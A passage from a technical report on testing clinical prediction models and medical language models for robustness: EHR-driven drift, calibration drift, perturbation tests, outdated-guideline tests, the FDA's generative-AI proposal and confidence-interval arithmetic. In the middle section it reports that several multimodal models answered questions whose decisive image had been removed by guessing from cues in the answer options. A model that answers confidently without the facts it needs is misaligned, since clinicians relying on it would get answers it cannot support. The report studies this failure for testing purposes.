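| LSTM (neural network for sequences) | 0.22 | 0.13 |
| GRU-D (neural network that handles gaps) | 0.18 | 0.07 |

Yearly retraining was not enough to protect the models that used the original items. Only GRU-D began to recover, after about two years of data from the new system. Automatic grouping with a medical dictionary helped logistic regression and GRU-D but not the other two models.

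Testing on a random split overestimated how well the random forest would perform in future years, especially with the original items. With those items, the model scored 0.82 on the random split but averaged 0.76 across future years. With grouped items, the figures were 0.86 and 0.85.

An unprepared hospital might see the drop of 0.29, but matching old and new item numbers before the switch would avoid much of it. The tester can check the matching by exporting the same patients' records from both systems and comparing the model's scores.

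### The same hospital after the switch

Guo, Pfohl and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluation of domain generalization and adaptation on improving model robustness*, studied the same hospital from 2008 to 2019, using only records from the new software. They trained neural networks on patients from 2008–2010 and tested them on later three-year groups. Four hours after admission to intensive care, the networks predicted death, a long stay, the need for a ventilator, and sepsis. AUROC fell most for sepsis, by 0.090.

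The researchers translated this into results for 100 patients, 11 of whom develop sepsis, at a cut-off of 10%.

| Training data | Test data | Sensitivity | Specificity | Missed cases | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2008–2010 | 2008–2010 | 65% | 72% | 4 | 25 |
| 2008–2010 | 2017–2019 | 57% | 64% | 5 | 32 |
| 2008–2016 | 2017–2019 | 76% | 68% | 3 | 29 |
| 2008–2016, with adaptation | 2017–2019 | 75% | 68% | 3 | 28 |
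| 2017–2019 | 2017–2019 | 61% | 74% | 4 | 23 |

Sensitivity and specificity both fell by 8 points, so moving the cut-off could not have restored both. A model allowed to lose no more than 5 points would have failed.

Guo and colleagues tried two kinds of method for making models more robust. One looks for patterns that hold in every year group, and the other also uses data from up to 1,500 recent patients whose outcomes are unknown. Neither did consistently better than ordinary training on the 2008–2016 data.

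They did not investigate why sepsis prediction worsened most. Zhou and colleagues found that predictions of death stayed fairly stable in the same database, so a good replay result for one outcome is weak evidence about another, even at the same hospital.

### Calibration drift

Slow changes often leave the AUROC intact but make the predicted risks wrong. Researchers call this calibration drift. Davis, Lasko and colleagues (2017), in *Calibration drift in regression and machine learning models for acute kidney injury*, built seven models on patients admitted to US veterans' hospitals in 2003 and tested them on the next nine years. The AUROC stayed around 0.75, but every model increasingly overestimated the risk of acute kidney injury. According to *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model*, the share of patients who developed the injury fell from 7.7% to 6.2% over the same period,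 while patients became older and more had a history of diabetes or cancer.

The same review describes a more extreme case, in which EuroSCORE, a model that predicts death in hospital after heart surgery, was tested on 317,292 operations in Great Britain and Ireland from 2001 to 2011. Actual mortality fell from 4.1% to 2.8%, but the average predicted risk rose from 5.6% to 7.6%. Predicted deaths therefore went from 1.4 times actual deaths to 2.7 times. Patients were sicker according to the model's inputs, yet a smaller share of them died, so both the inputs and their link to the outcome had changed.

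Davis, Lasko and colleagues (2018), in *Calibration Drift Among Regression and Machine Learning Models for Hospital Mortality*, repeated the seven-model comparison for death within 30 days, starting with patients from 2006. *Performance Drift of Clinical Prediction Models*, which covers both outcomes, reports that AUROCs stayed stable while calibration worsened for all methods. Random forests and neural networks drifted less than regressions. Logistic regression had held up well over time in Zhou and colleagues' tests, but those tests measured only how well the models ranked patients. A replay should therefore report both calibration and AUROC for every period.

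### Building models that age slowly

Developers can also try to anticipate change when they build a model. *Adversarial Drift-Aware Predictive Transfer* (Xiong, Guo and colleagues, 2026) presents a method called ADAPT and uses it to predict suicide attempts within a year, based on the records of 412,943 mental health patients from Mass General Brigham, a hospital group in Boston.

ADAPT fits a separate regression to each year's data, then forms weighted mixtures of these regressions and keeps those that predict recent patients reasonably well. These mixtures represent plausible futures, and the method selects the model with the best worst-case performance across them. If the newest regression fits recent patients better than any mixture of the older ones, the formula returns it unchanged. ADAPT therefore helps mainly when recent data are scarce or noisy.

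The researchers measured ageing as the share of a new model's advantage over chance that an older model has lost:

Loss = (AUROC of new model − AUROC of old model) / (AUROC of new model − 0.5)

| Method | Loss after 2 years | Loss after 8 years |
|---|---|---|
| ADAPT | 2.6% | 7.7% |
| One regression on all past years | 5.1% | 12.1% |
| Maximin, which guards against the worst past year | 3.5% | 5.2% |

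A loss of 7.7% would lower the AUROC of a model that scored 0.815 when new to about 0.79. Maximin lost least over eight years but started from a much lower level. In its worst year, a new maximin model had an AUROC of 0.721, against 0.833 for ADAPT. A degradation limit alone would favour maximin, but a high enough performance floor would rule it out. ADAPT lost a similar amount, 2.6% in two years, when the researchers tested the Boston models on patients from Duke University's hospitals in North Carolina.

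The study measured only the AUROC, so it doesn't show whether ADAPT prevents calibration drift. It also used diagnosis groups that combine related codes, which probably reduced the effect of the switch from ICD-9 to ICD-10, much as grouping did in Nestor and colleagues' study.

Pre-training on large collections of health records may also help. *EHR foundation models improve robustness in the presence of temporal distribution shift* compared models on tasks where performance had declined. After five to nine years, AUROC had fallen by an average of 3% for a pre-trained model and 7% for a logistic regression.

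### Editing data to mimic a planned change

A replay covers only changes that have already happened. To test a planned change, the tester edits recent records to look as they would after the change, then reruns the locked model on them.

A new laboratory assay is the easiest change to test. The laboratory measures a set of blood samples with both the old and the new assay and works out how the results differ. The tester then converts every old result in the test data to its equivalent on the new assay and adds the new assay's random error.

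Replacing a whole questionnaire is harder, because some questions have no counterpart in the new version. Zhuo, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *BFHD*, describe a method for finding the items that can be translated in both directions. In a test on two sets of cognitive assessments, every item the method selected using earlier patients still met the method's criterion in later patients. But the criterion was loose, and a risk model may need more accurate translations.

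A guideline that calls for earlier treatment changes outcomes as well as inputs. Suppose the hospital expects earlier antibiotics to prevent 100 of the 500 sepsis cases in the sepsis alert's test data. The tester relabels 100 of those patients as not having sepsis, but the test result depends on which patients are relabeled.

| Cases prevented | Sensitivity | Specificity | Share of flags that are correct |
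|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85% | 80% | 32% |
| 100 chosen at random | 85% | 79% | 26% |
| 100 chosen from flagged patients | 81% | 78% | 25% |

The last row may be more realistic, because the alert is likely to flag patients with the clearest signs, and they may benefit most from a faster response. If the model's predicted total of 500 cases was correct before the change, it is now a quarter too high in both scenarios. If the model uses the recorded times of antibiotics and blood cultures, the tester also has to move those times. Because nobody knows the true effect in advance, the plan should set a range, such as 5%, 20% and 40% of cases prevented.

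### When the model changes its own results

The alert itself could produce the figures in the last row by working as intended. If nurses act on its flags and prevent 100 cases of sepsis, its measured sensitivity drops from 85% to 81%, and more of its flags look like false alarms.

Retraining on these records could harm patients. The new model would learn that patients with those warning signs often stay well, but not that early treatment was the reason, so it might stop flagging them.

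Using a model in practice can make it look more accurate than it is, because doctors may test flagged patients more thoroughly and overlook sepsis in the others. Suppose an alert flags 425 of 500 patients with sepsis, a sensitivity of 85%. If 30 of the 75 patients it misses are never diagnosed, the records show only 470 cases. The measured sensitivity rises to 425/470, or about 90%, although the alert still misses 75 patients.

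The hospital can avoid both problems before launch by running the model silently, storing its scores without showing them to staff. Once the alert is in use, comparing wards with and without it gives a better estimate of its effect than its accuracy figures do. A replay should mark the date any earlier model went into use, because outcomes after that date may partly reflect how staff responded to it.

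### Does past change predict future change?

Zhou and colleagues argue that past shifts may to some extent repeat, so a model that performed adequately through them deserves more confidence. The lung cancer results support this, because models trained on some data without the 1988 codes still performed adequately when those codes disappeared. ADAPT relies on a similar assumption, since its plausible futures are mixtures of past and present. Xiong and colleagues acknowledge that an unprecedented event, such as a new pandemic, would need other strategies.

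*Performance Drift in a Nationally Deployed Population Health Risk Algorithm* (Kolla, Linn and colleagues, 2025) shows how a period of stable performance can mislead. The study examined a model that estimates which US veterans will be admitted to hospital or die within 90 days. Its developers trained it on data from 2016, and the researchers recalculated its scores for about 5 million veterans each year. They found no significant drift in any performance measure between 2016 and 2018, so a test on data from those years would have been reassuring.

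COVID-19 changed how veterans used healthcare. The share of high-risk flags that were correct fell from 18.3% for scores from the end of 2016 to 14.3% for scores from the end of 2020. The AUROC remained stable, but calibration was poor for the patients with the highest predicted risks.

Most of the drop in the share of correct flags follows from a prior shift, as the share of veterans who had the outcome fell from 3.8% to 3.0%. With unchanged sensitivity and specificity, this alone would have lowered the share of correct flags to about 14.9%. The model had also been in use since January 2019, so care prompted by its flags may have prevented some hospital stays. The study does not estimate this effect.

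The Boston hospital's history has the same weakness. A replay that stopped in 2007 would have contained no change of record software, however many patients it included, and even one that covers the 2008 switch contains only one change. With many patients, the loss of performance after that switch can be estimated precisely, but the estimate doesn't show how large the loss will be after the next one.

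The tester should therefore list which kinds of change occurred during the replay period and how often. If a kind of change is missing, the tester can partly make up for it with data edited to imitate the change, or with records from a hospital that has already gone through it. The hospital has to rely on monitoring after approval to detect the effects of changes that nobody foresaw.

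## Testing language models on clinical text

The sepsis alert calculates a score from fields, while a language model may take a free-text note and produce an answer, a summary or a recommendation. Because a note has no empty field to mark a missing fact and no sensor reading to shift, the tester has to edit the text itself. The tester also has to judge what the model writes, because an answer can be partly right.

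Take an invented assistant that reads emergency department notes and recommends an antibiotic. The three conditions now look like this:

| Condition | Form in free text | Test | What to count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing data | The note omits a penicillin allergy | Delete a decisive fact | Answers in which the model asks, abstains or guesses |
| Measurement noise | Typing errors, other wording, irrelevant detail | Rewrite the note without changing its clinical content | Recommendations that change |
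| Practice change | The guideline now prefers a different drug | Ask about guidelines revised after the model's training date | Answers that follow the new advice, the old advice or a mixture |

### Running each case several times

Most language models choose each word partly at random, so the same note can lead to different recommendations. Suppose the assistant recommends the right drug in 90% of runs on each note and the same wrong drug in the other 10%. Two runs on an unchanged note will then disagree 18% of the time:

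Disagreement = 2 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.18

Suppose a model chooses between two recommendations and is right in 90% of independent runs, whether the note is original or rewritten. If a tester runs each version once, the recommendations will differ for an expected 18% of notes by chance alone (0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9). If rewriting lowers the share of right answers to 70%, the expected disagreement rises to 34% (0.9 × 0.3 + 0.1 × 0.7). The tester needs to know the 18% chance rate to interpret the 34%.

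Repeated runs also distinguish assistants with the same average accuracy. One assistant might be right every time on 90 of 100 notes and wrong every time on the other 10. Another might be right in 90% of runs on every note. Both are 90% accurate, but over ten runs the first is right all ten times on 90 notes and the second on about 35 (0.9¹⁰ = 0.35). A doctor who doubts the second assistant's answer can ask again and will probably get the right drug, whereas the first assistant will repeat its mistake.

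For a language model, the tester also locks the settings, instructions and document search. Running the model ten times on 50 notes produces 500 answers but still covers only 50 patients, so the confidence intervals have to be based on the number of notes.

### Deleting a decisive fact

In each note, a clinician marks the fact that determines the recommendation. The tester then deletes every direct or indirect mention of it. For example, a note that no longer lists a penicillin allergy may still mention a rash after amoxicillin, a type of penicillin. A second clinician reads the shortened note and confirms that nobody could safely choose a drug from it. The tester also needs control notes that lack only an irrelevant fact, because a model that responds to every note with a question would otherwise get a perfect score.

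Graders record whether the model asks for the missing fact, declines to recommend a drug, or guesses. The plan has to state in advance how to count answers that fall in between, such as "amoxicillin, unless the patient is allergic".

Accuracy is the wrong measure here. If 10% of the patients are allergic to penicillin, an assistant that always recommends amoxicillin will be right for the other 90%, while one that always asks about allergies will score zero.

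In *The Illusion of Readiness*, Gu, Fu and colleagues at Microsoft (2025) ran a similar test with images. They gave six models multiple-choice questions based on two medical journals, NEJM and JAMA. Each question paired a short case with at least one image, such as a scan or a skin photograph. They removed the images, then looked separately at 175 NEJM questions that clinicians agreed nobody could answer without them.

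| Model | All NEJM questions, with images | All NEJM questions, without images | The 175 questions, without images |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 80.9% | 67.6% | 37.7% |
| o3 | 80.9% | 67.0% | 37.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 80.0% | 65.0% | 37.1% |
| o4-mini | 75.9% | 66.5% | 33.7% |
| GPT-4o | 66.9% | 37.3% | 3.4% |

The sixth model, DeepSeek-VL2, scored only 33.2% on the NEJM questions even with the images.

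Random guessing on the 175 questions would score 20%. Four models scored much higher than that even without the image they needed, and further tests suggest they used cues in the answer options. Shuffling the options lowered GPT-5's score from 37.7% to 32.0%, and replacing all four wrong options with unrelated ones lowered it to 20%. GPT-4o scored badly because it often refused to answer, which is the safer response when the image is missing.

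Gu and colleagues also replaced one wrong option with "Unknown" to give the models a way to abstain, but accuracy rose by 5 to 8 points. Ruling out "Unknown" and guessing at random among the other options would raise accuracy by about as much, from one in five to one in four.

These results probably overstate how often the models would guess in a hospital, because the prompts told them to reply only with one of the options. Many of the questions are available online, so the models may have memorised some answers. A manufacturer should test its model on unpublished notes and let it reply freely.

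The reverse test changes the decisive fact instead of deleting it. Gu and colleagues replaced the image in 40 questions with one that made a previously wrong option correct. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 83.3% to 51.7%, although some of the new images may have been harder to read. For the antibiotic assistant, the tester would change "no known allergies" to "allergic to penicillin" and check that the recommended drug changes.

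### Rewriting the case

For the noise test, the tester rewrites each note in several ways. One version might contain typing errors, another might turn "pt c/o cough x3d" into a full sentence, and a third might add an irrelevant detail, such as that the patient came by bus. A clinician checks that the clinical content is the same in every version. The tester then counts how many of the model's recommendations change and subtracts the number that change when the model is rerun on the original notes.

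*Performance of Large Language Models Under Input Variability in Health Care Applications* (Joshi, 2026, *JMIR AI*) reports a large test of this kind. The study introduced typing errors, replaced words with others that sound alike ("decease" for "disease"), or deleted words, each at three levels. It tested GPT, Llama and BlueBERT, an older medical model that classifies text. All three models judged the emotion in tweets and sorted medical abstracts by disease, and GPT and Llama also answered questions about medical notes.

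The article reports that performance was stable or better in 151 of 270 cases (56%). That total counts each combination of model, task, alteration and level three or four times, once per metric. Counting each combination once leaves 72:

| Alteration | Improved | Fell by less than 5% | Fell by 5–50% | Fell by more than 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typing errors | 4 | 11 | 9 | 0 |
| Sound-alike words | 1 | 16 | 7 | 0 |
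| Deleted words | 0 | 8 | 12 | 4 |

Deleting words did the most harm, which fits the idea that a missing fact is worse than a misspelt one. But the researchers chose the words at random, so the test doesn't show how a model performs when a decisive fact is missing. The tweets also skew the overall results, accounting for 12 of the 15 cases in which performance fell by more than half. Without them, performance was stable or better in two thirds of cases.

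Some of the improvements are not reassuring either. One abstract described gallbladder cancer, which the dataset labels as a digestive disease. The model labelled it a tumour, which counted as an error. When the researchers altered words such as "carcinoma", the text no longer clearly mentioned cancer, so the model chose the expected label.

Joshi reports average performance, in which changed answers can cancel out, as changed flags did in the sepsis example. The severity levels also need adjusting for hospital use. At the highest level, the target was typing errors in 50% of characters, far more than a hurried nurse would make.

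*The MedPerturb Dataset* (2025) comes closer to counting how often advice changes. It contains clinical cases in which the patient's gender, the language style or the text format has been changed. Clinicians and language models judged whether each patient could manage at home, whether they needed a clinic visit, and whether they needed further resources such as tests. When the clinical content stayed the same, changes in gender and style altered the models' recommendations more than the clinicians'.

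That comparison helps set a limit, because clinicians are not perfectly consistent either. The tester should exclude cases in which the change matters medically. A patient's sex, for example, affects the possible causes of lower abdominal pain. The tester should also report the direction of each change, since wrongly sending a patient home is usually more dangerous than an unnecessary visit.

### Asking about revised guidelines

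In 2024, the European Association of Urology advised doctors to consider the drug sacituzumab govitecan for some patients with urothelial cancer, which starts in the lining of the urinary tract. It removed the advice in 2025, after the drug's US approval for that cancer was withdrawn. *Dense Clinical Contrasts Enhance Medical Knowledge Updating in Large Language Models* (2026) uses this case to show how a model trained on older text can recommend a treatment that guidelines no longer support. The model can also cite evidence that was valid when that text was written, which makes the error harder to spot.

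The tester collects recommendations that changed after the model's training date and writes a patient case for each in which the old and new advice lead to different decisions. Using new guidelines without checking what changed would make the test too easy. *A Decade-Scale Benchmark Evaluating LLMs' Clinical Practice Guidelines Detection and Adherence* (2026) found that GPT-4o, released in May 2024, followed some recommendations in guidelines published later. In a review of 20 such cases, the reasons included that some new guidelines had kept older advice and that some recommendations, such as showing empathy, described what the model did anyway.

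A model can fail because it has never been exposed to the new advice or because it cannot apply it. In *Large language models show systematic failures in incorporating evolving medical knowledge*, Zeng, Zhan and colleagues (2026) designed a test that can distinguish these causes. They collected 1,709 changes from successive versions of clinical guidelines. Models answered with no guideline text, with only the old recommendation, or with the old recommendation and evidence from the new guideline.

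The results below are for the last condition, which should be the easiest. The main grader, GPT-5, graded each answer on whether it recognised the change, was clinically correct, and included every clinically relevant part of the new advice.

| Model | Recognised the change | Clinically correct | Fully included the new advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 98.0% | 91.6% | 77.9% |
| Phi-4 | 93.9% | 84.6% | 67.5% |
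| MedGemma-27B (medical model) | 94.1% | 82.6% | 60.4% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 94.1% | 84.1% | 59.6% |
| Qwen3-4B | 90.8% | 80.2% | 58.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 87.4% | 74.0% | 50.7% |

Zeng and colleagues tested 14 models, including three versions of GPT-5.6. Even the best, GPT-5.6 Sol, gave a clinically wrong answer in about one in 12 cases when the new evidence was in its prompt. A manufacturer therefore can't assume that connecting an assistant to an up-to-date guideline library will prevent such errors. GPT-5.6 Sol is the newest model named in any of these studies, and none of them covers the models that have since replaced it.

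How often Qwen3-4B kept outdated content depended on how the guideline had changed. It did so in 3.0% of answers when the guideline had added a recommendation, but in 10.7% when the guideline had changed how strong or certain a recommendation was. Additions made up almost a third of the test set, so the overall rate of 5.9% understates the risk for some other kinds of change. Telling the model to prioritize the revised evidence lowered the overall rate to 4.3% and raised clinical correctness from 80.2% to 82.6%, but did not significantly change how often the model included all the new advice.

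An incomplete answer is not always dangerous. Two clinicians reviewed 300 answers and found 144 incomplete, of which 61 were clinically wrong. The sample was not representative, so the proportion may differ in ordinary use. The share of clinically wrong answers is the better safety measure for approval, while incomplete answers help developers diagnose faults.

### Why one degradation figure fits poorly

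When a decisive fact is missing, a model should ask for it instead of answering, so its accuracy should drop. A limit on lost accuracy would penalise that drop. On the 175 questions that needed an image, it would favour GPT-5, which guessed, over GPT-4o, which often refused.

The average loss across several tests can also be a poor guide to the loss on each one. Without images, GPT-4o lost 29.6 points on the NEJM questions but only 1.0 on the JAMA questions, an average of about 15. Many of the JAMA questions may be answerable from the text alone.

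The robustness specification for the antibiotic assistant should therefore list separately how often the assistant guesses when a decisive fact is missing, how often its recommendation changes when the text is rewritten, and how often it gives clinically wrong answers about revised guidelines.

The sepsis alert has a fixed set of inputs, but a doctor can ask a chat assistant anything and then ask follow-up questions, so even a long list of tests covers only a small part of what users might type.

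### The FDA's competency-based proposal

The FDA is considering a way to deal with this openness. Its discussion paper *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, published in August 2026, invited comments on how to assess such devices, but it is not draft guidance and sets no requirements. As quoted in Mondaq's *FDA’s Generative AI Discussion Paper Signals A Break From The Past*, the agency reasons that examiners assess clinicians' knowledge and reasoning on a selection of cases, rather than every situation they may encounter, and combine this with other evidence. The FDA suggests assessing devices similarly, in two stages.

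The first stage is benchmarking, which means running large numbers of test cases without involving patients. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), an account by a firm that helps companies through FDA review, lists ten elements from which a manufacturer would choose according to the device's purpose and risk. Several match the tests above:

| Element | What it would cover |
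|---|---|
| Information gathering | Follow-up questions, reaching a conclusion too early |
| Uncertainty | False confidence about contested or outdated information |
| Clinical knowledge | Current guidelines, drug interactions, reasons not to give a treatment |
| Robustness | Repeated runs, paraphrases, order of the input, long conversations |
| Staying within scope | Manipulation by users, drifting off the task, refusing too often |

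The manufacturer would test the finished product, because its instructions and safeguards can change how the underlying model behaves. Experts independent of both the manufacturer and the model's developer would grade the answers. Another language model could grade them if it were also independent of both. Zeng and colleagues' main grader, GPT-5, would not qualify for a device built on GPT-5.6, because OpenAI makes both models.

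The second stage is clinical confirmation, which checks whether the device works in real or realistic conditions. Innolitics lists five approaches, in order of increasing rigour:

1. Run the device on data from past patients.
2. Run it silently during care.
3. Have it interact with trained actors who play patients.
4. Ask clinicians to judge its answers on real cases.
5. Conduct a prospective study, in some cases a randomised trial.

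The choice would depend on how independently the device acts and how much harm a wrong output could do. If a question has no single right answer, the manufacturer could compare the device with the consensus of a clinician panel or with a median clinician.

The proposal does not specify how good a result must be. In *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), the law firm Covington points out that the FDA does not describe how much scrutiny to expect at each level of risk. The agency also asks whether it could accept more uncertainty before approval in return for closer monitoring afterwards.

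### Objections to the proposal

The FDA received more than 500 comments, according to RAPS's *GenAI*, a report from a professional society for regulatory specialists. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026), a business federation whose members include device manufacturers and AI developers, objects to the idea of general competency. It wants manufacturers to test each of a device's intended tasks and show where the device is reliable and where it is not.

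The evidence partly supports this. In Zeng and colleagues' study, models recognised almost every change in the guidelines but often failed to apply it fully, so a good recognition score would have been misleading. The weak links between stress tests in D'Amour and colleagues' study suggest the same problem. Under the FDA's proposal, manufacturers can already choose tests to fit the intended use, and clinical confirmation would catch some of the remaining failures. It is harder to say how far a good benchmark result supports conclusions about untested tasks.

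The U.S. Chamber of Commerce also argues that the two risk scales lack clear criteria, so manufacturers and reviewers could rate similar devices differently. It worries that a small difference in rating could lead to very different requirements. Vaidya (2026) reports in *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* that groups representing healthcare providers want technology companies to be held responsible for safety and performance, because the companies are best equipped to evaluate their products.

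Lawyers have questioned whether the FDA could adopt the approach. The commentary published by Mondaq concludes that adopting it would almost certainly require changes to the law, and Law360's *FDA 'Competency' Take On AI Regs Sparks Legal Concerns* reports doubts about the agency's authority over devices that can do a doctor's work. But Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input On How To Regulate Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* reports that the director of the FDA's digital health centre has said the goal is formal guidance. Covington expects that the guidance could take months or years.

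## Measuring the loss

A stress test produces two model outputs for each patient, one from the original record and one from the worsened record. To judge whether the model stays within its degradation limit, the tester has to calculate the performance loss from these outputs and estimate its uncertainty.

### Absolute and relative loss

Suppose missing lactate values lower the invented sepsis alert's sensitivity from 85% to 81%. The absolute loss is 4 percentage points, and the relative loss is 4.7% (4/85). The number of missed patients rises from 75 to 95, an increase of 27%. All three figures describe the same 20 additional missed patients, and the gaps between the figures depend on the model's starting sensitivity.

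| Sensitivity, clean to stressed | Absolute loss | Relative loss | Rise in missed patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| 98% to 94% | 4 points | 4.1% | 200% |
| 85% to 81% | 4 points | 4.7% | 27% |
| 60% to 56% | 4 points | 6.7% | 10% |

An absolute limit is easier to interpret, because a 4-point loss of sensitivity always means four more missed patients per 100 with the disease. A relative limit allows models with higher sensitivity to lose more points. *Multi-vendor evaluation of artificial intelligence as an independent reader for double reading*, a study of breast screening, counted a result as acceptable if it was above 0.9 times the comparator's. Under that rule, a model could lose up to 8.5 points if the comparator's sensitivity was 85%, but only 5 points if it was 50%.

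The plan has to specify whether the loss is absolute or relative. *TRIAGE*, a framework for assessing clinical AI, gives "less than 5% drop in F1-score" as an example of a limit. A model that starts at 0.80 would have to stay above 0.75 if the drop is absolute, or above 0.76 if it is relative. The F1 score combines sensitivity with the share of flags that are correct. Van Calster and colleagues advise against using it, partly because it ignores the patients whom a model correctly leaves unflagged.

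Absolute losses can make weak models look robust, because these models have less performance to lose. *GRAPE-Bench* (2026), a test of models that answer questions about videos, found larger drops in accuracy on basic questions than on more advanced ones, where accuracy was lower to begin with. The performance floor guards against approving a weak model because its loss is small.

### Which measure to report

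| Measure | When to report it | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity and specificity at the shipped cut-off | Staff act on a flag | Scores that move without crossing the cut-off |
| AUROC | Staff use the ranking, or the tester wants to know why flags changed | A shift in everyone's score |
| Calibration error | Staff see the predicted risk or base decisions on it | Poor ranking |
| Alarms per day | Each flag takes staff time | Whether the alarms are correct |

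Nurses act on the sepsis alert's flags, so the limits on performance loss should apply to its sensitivity and specificity. Over 5,000 admissions, a 4-point loss in sensitivity means 20 more missed patients, while the same loss in specificity means 180 more false alarms. In a hospital with 50 admissions a day, that is one more missed patient every five days or almost two more false alarms every day. Net benefit combines missed patients and false alarms in a single figure, weighting each by its harm.

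Calibration error usually means the average gap between predicted and observed risk across groups of patients. Van Calster and colleagues point out that this measure depends on how the tester groups patients and doesn't show whether the predicted risks are too high or too low. The ratio of observed to predicted cases shows the direction. For ADNEX, the ovarian tumour model, the ratio was 1.23, meaning there were 23% more cancers than predicted.

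Comparing calibration with AUROC also shows whether simply rescaling a model's probabilities could repair the loss. The model in *A Leakage-Aware Multimodal Evaluation Framework for Early Intraoperative Acute Kidney Injury Prediction* (Nguyen, Le and colleagues, 2026) had a calibration error of 0.350, although only 7.5% of patients had acute kidney injury. Rescaling its probabilities cut the error to 0.005 and left the ranking largely unchanged. Rescaling can't repair a lower AUROC, because it keeps patients in the same order. It also suits lasting changes, such as a new laboratory assay, better than intermittent faults.

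If a clinician makes the final decision, the loss in the model's output may differ from the loss that affects patients. *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening* (Warren, Venton and colleagues, 2026) compared two human readers with one human reader plus an AI system from Google. When a recall by either reader counted, sensitivity was 55.7% for the two humans and 65.4% with the AI. After pairs of readers had settled the cases that needed arbitration, sensitivity was 48.0% and 49.2%. The readers had overruled many of the AI's correct recalls, so most of its advantage disappeared. Arbitration could also reduce how much a loss in the AI's performance affects patients.

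### Scoring the same patients twice

Both runs use the same patients, so the tester can count those whose flags changed. In the sepsis example, 30 of the 500 patients with sepsis lose their flag and 10 gain one.

| | Flag when stressed | No flag when stressed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flag when clean | 395 | 30 | 425 |
| No flag when clean | 10 | 65 | 75 |
| Total | 405 | 95 | 500 |

The tester should report both numbers. Losing 20 flags and gaining none would give the same loss, but only half as many patients would get a different result. Gained flags are also weak evidence of improvement. *Diagnosing Corruption-Induced Reliability Failures in Vision-Language Models* (2025) found that stronger image faults damaged correct answers more but also moved more wrong answers towards the right one. It interprets this as instability rather than real correction.

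Hengelbrock, Konietschke and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing non-inferiority for binary matched-pairs data with missing values*, give the standard formula for the uncertainty of such paired results:

Loss = share lost − share gained = 0.06 − 0.02 = 0.04

Standard error = √[(share lost + share gained − loss²) / n] = √[(0.06 + 0.02 − 0.04²) / 500] = 0.0125

The loss is 4.0 points, with a standard error of 1.25 points. The 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the estimate, from about 1.5 to 6.5 points. If the clean and stressed results came from two separate groups of 500 patients, the standard error would be 2.4 points and the upper bound would be about 8.6 points.

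If the limit is 5 points, a choice that needs clinical justification, the alert fails because the upper bound on its loss is 6.5. The true loss may still be 5 points or less, but the test has not ruled out a larger one. Judging the alert by the estimate of 4.0 would be too lenient, because a model with a true loss of exactly 5 points would pass about half the time. Using the upper bound reduces that to about 2.5%. The FDA draft likewise describes conclusions about diagnostic accuracy in general as "not generally acceptable" in the primary analysis if they rest on point estimates alone.

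A worse mistake is to conclude that there is no loss because the clean and stressed results do not differ significantly. By that standard, a model would almost always pass if the test were small enough. *Evaluating rural health outcomes* cites a review of 88 medical studies from the 1990s that investigated or claimed equivalence, 67% of which based the claim on a non-significant difference.

The plan also has to name the method for calculating the confidence interval, because the choice can change whether a result passes. *Confidence interval of risk difference by different statistical methods* recalculated results from antibiotic trials that tested whether one treatment was no more than a set margin worse than another. Of 216 comparisons, 170 passed with the simplest method and 165 with the two strictest.

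For AUROC and calibration, the tester can use a paired bootstrap. The tester draws 5,000 patients at random from the original 5,000, allowing repeats and keeping each patient's clean and stressed scores together, then recalculates the loss. After repeating this a few thousand times, the tester uses the 97.5th percentile of the results as the upper bound. If the alert scores patients every hour, the tester has to draw whole patients rather than single scores, because the FDA warns in its draft that the interval will otherwise be too narrow.

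### How many patients a pass requires

The number of patients needed depends mainly on the gap between the loss and the limit:

n = (share lost + share gained − loss²) × (1.96 / gap)²

With a loss of 4 points and a limit of 5, the gap is 0.01 and n is 0.0784 × 196², or about 3,000 patients with sepsis. If a new test of that size gave exactly the same rates, the upper bound would equal the limit. Results vary from sample to sample, so a model with these true rates would have only an even chance of passing. An 80% chance requires about 6,150 patients with sepsis, or records from 61,500 admissions if sepsis occurs in 10% of them.

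A more robust model needs far fewer patients. If 20 of 500 patients lost their flag and 10 gained one, the loss would be 2.0 points with an upper bound of 4.1, so 500 patients would be enough. A wider limit also reduces the number needed. *Evaluation of single-view contrast-enhanced mammography as novel reading strategy* planned for only 112 cancers, with a limit of 10 points and a slightly less strict interval. That number is consistent with a calculation that assumes no true difference, which leaves the full 10 points between the expected loss and the limit.

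### When two faults occur together

Many robustness tests worsen one input at a time. *Reliability-Aware Probabilistic Fusion for Multimodal Learning with Incomplete Evidence* (2026), for example, does this with chest X-rays, heart traces and laboratory values at three severities. But a patient may have both a missing lactate value and a wrong blood pressure, and the combined loss depends on which patients each fault causes the model to stop flagging.

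Suppose missing lactate removes 20 flags and noisy blood pressure removes 15, and ignore gained flags for simplicity.

| Patients affected | Flags lost with both faults | Combined loss |
|---|---|---|
| The 15 are among the 20 | 20 | 4 points |
| No overlap | 35 | 7 points |
| No overlap, and 30 more patients lose their flag only when both faults occur | 65 | 13 points |

Each fault alone lowers performance by 4 points or less. The result in the last row could occur if the model uses blood pressure to make up for missing lactate, and lactate to make up for missing blood pressure. One fault can also cancel the effect of another in the same input. For example, an error in a lactate value has no effect if the value is missing.

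*What Would Removing This Corruption Change?* (2026) gives an extreme example of overlap in a model that controls a robot. When the lighting was altered and the camera shifted, correcting the lighting alone reduced the estimated risk of failure by 0.04, correcting the camera alone by 0.19, and correcting both by 0.86. The camera shift alone therefore added 0.82 to the risk, and the altered lighting alone added 0.67. These sum to 1.49, an impossible increase in a probability, but the two faults together added only 0.86 because either one was usually enough to cause failure. In a second robot model, the effects mostly did add up, so a tester can't assume that one model's pattern applies to another.

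### Choosing which combinations to run

The test plan for the sepsis alert covers three faults, each absent, mild, expected or severe, which gives 4³ = 64 combinations. A fourth fault would raise the total to 256. A small model can score 5,000 records under every combination quickly, but testing them all is impractical for a language model whose answers clinicians have to grade.

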